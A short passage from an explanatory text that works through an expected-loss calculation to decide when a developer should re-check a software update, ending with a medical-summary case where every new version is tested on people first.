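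0.3 × 0.88 × 6 × $800 ≈ $1,270,

slightly more than the check costs. If a minor update has only a 5% chance of doing so, the saving is about $210 and the developer can wait.

If a bad summary of discharge instructions could lead a patient to take the wrong dose, L is so large that any interval between checks is too long. The developer should test each new version on people before any patient relies on it.
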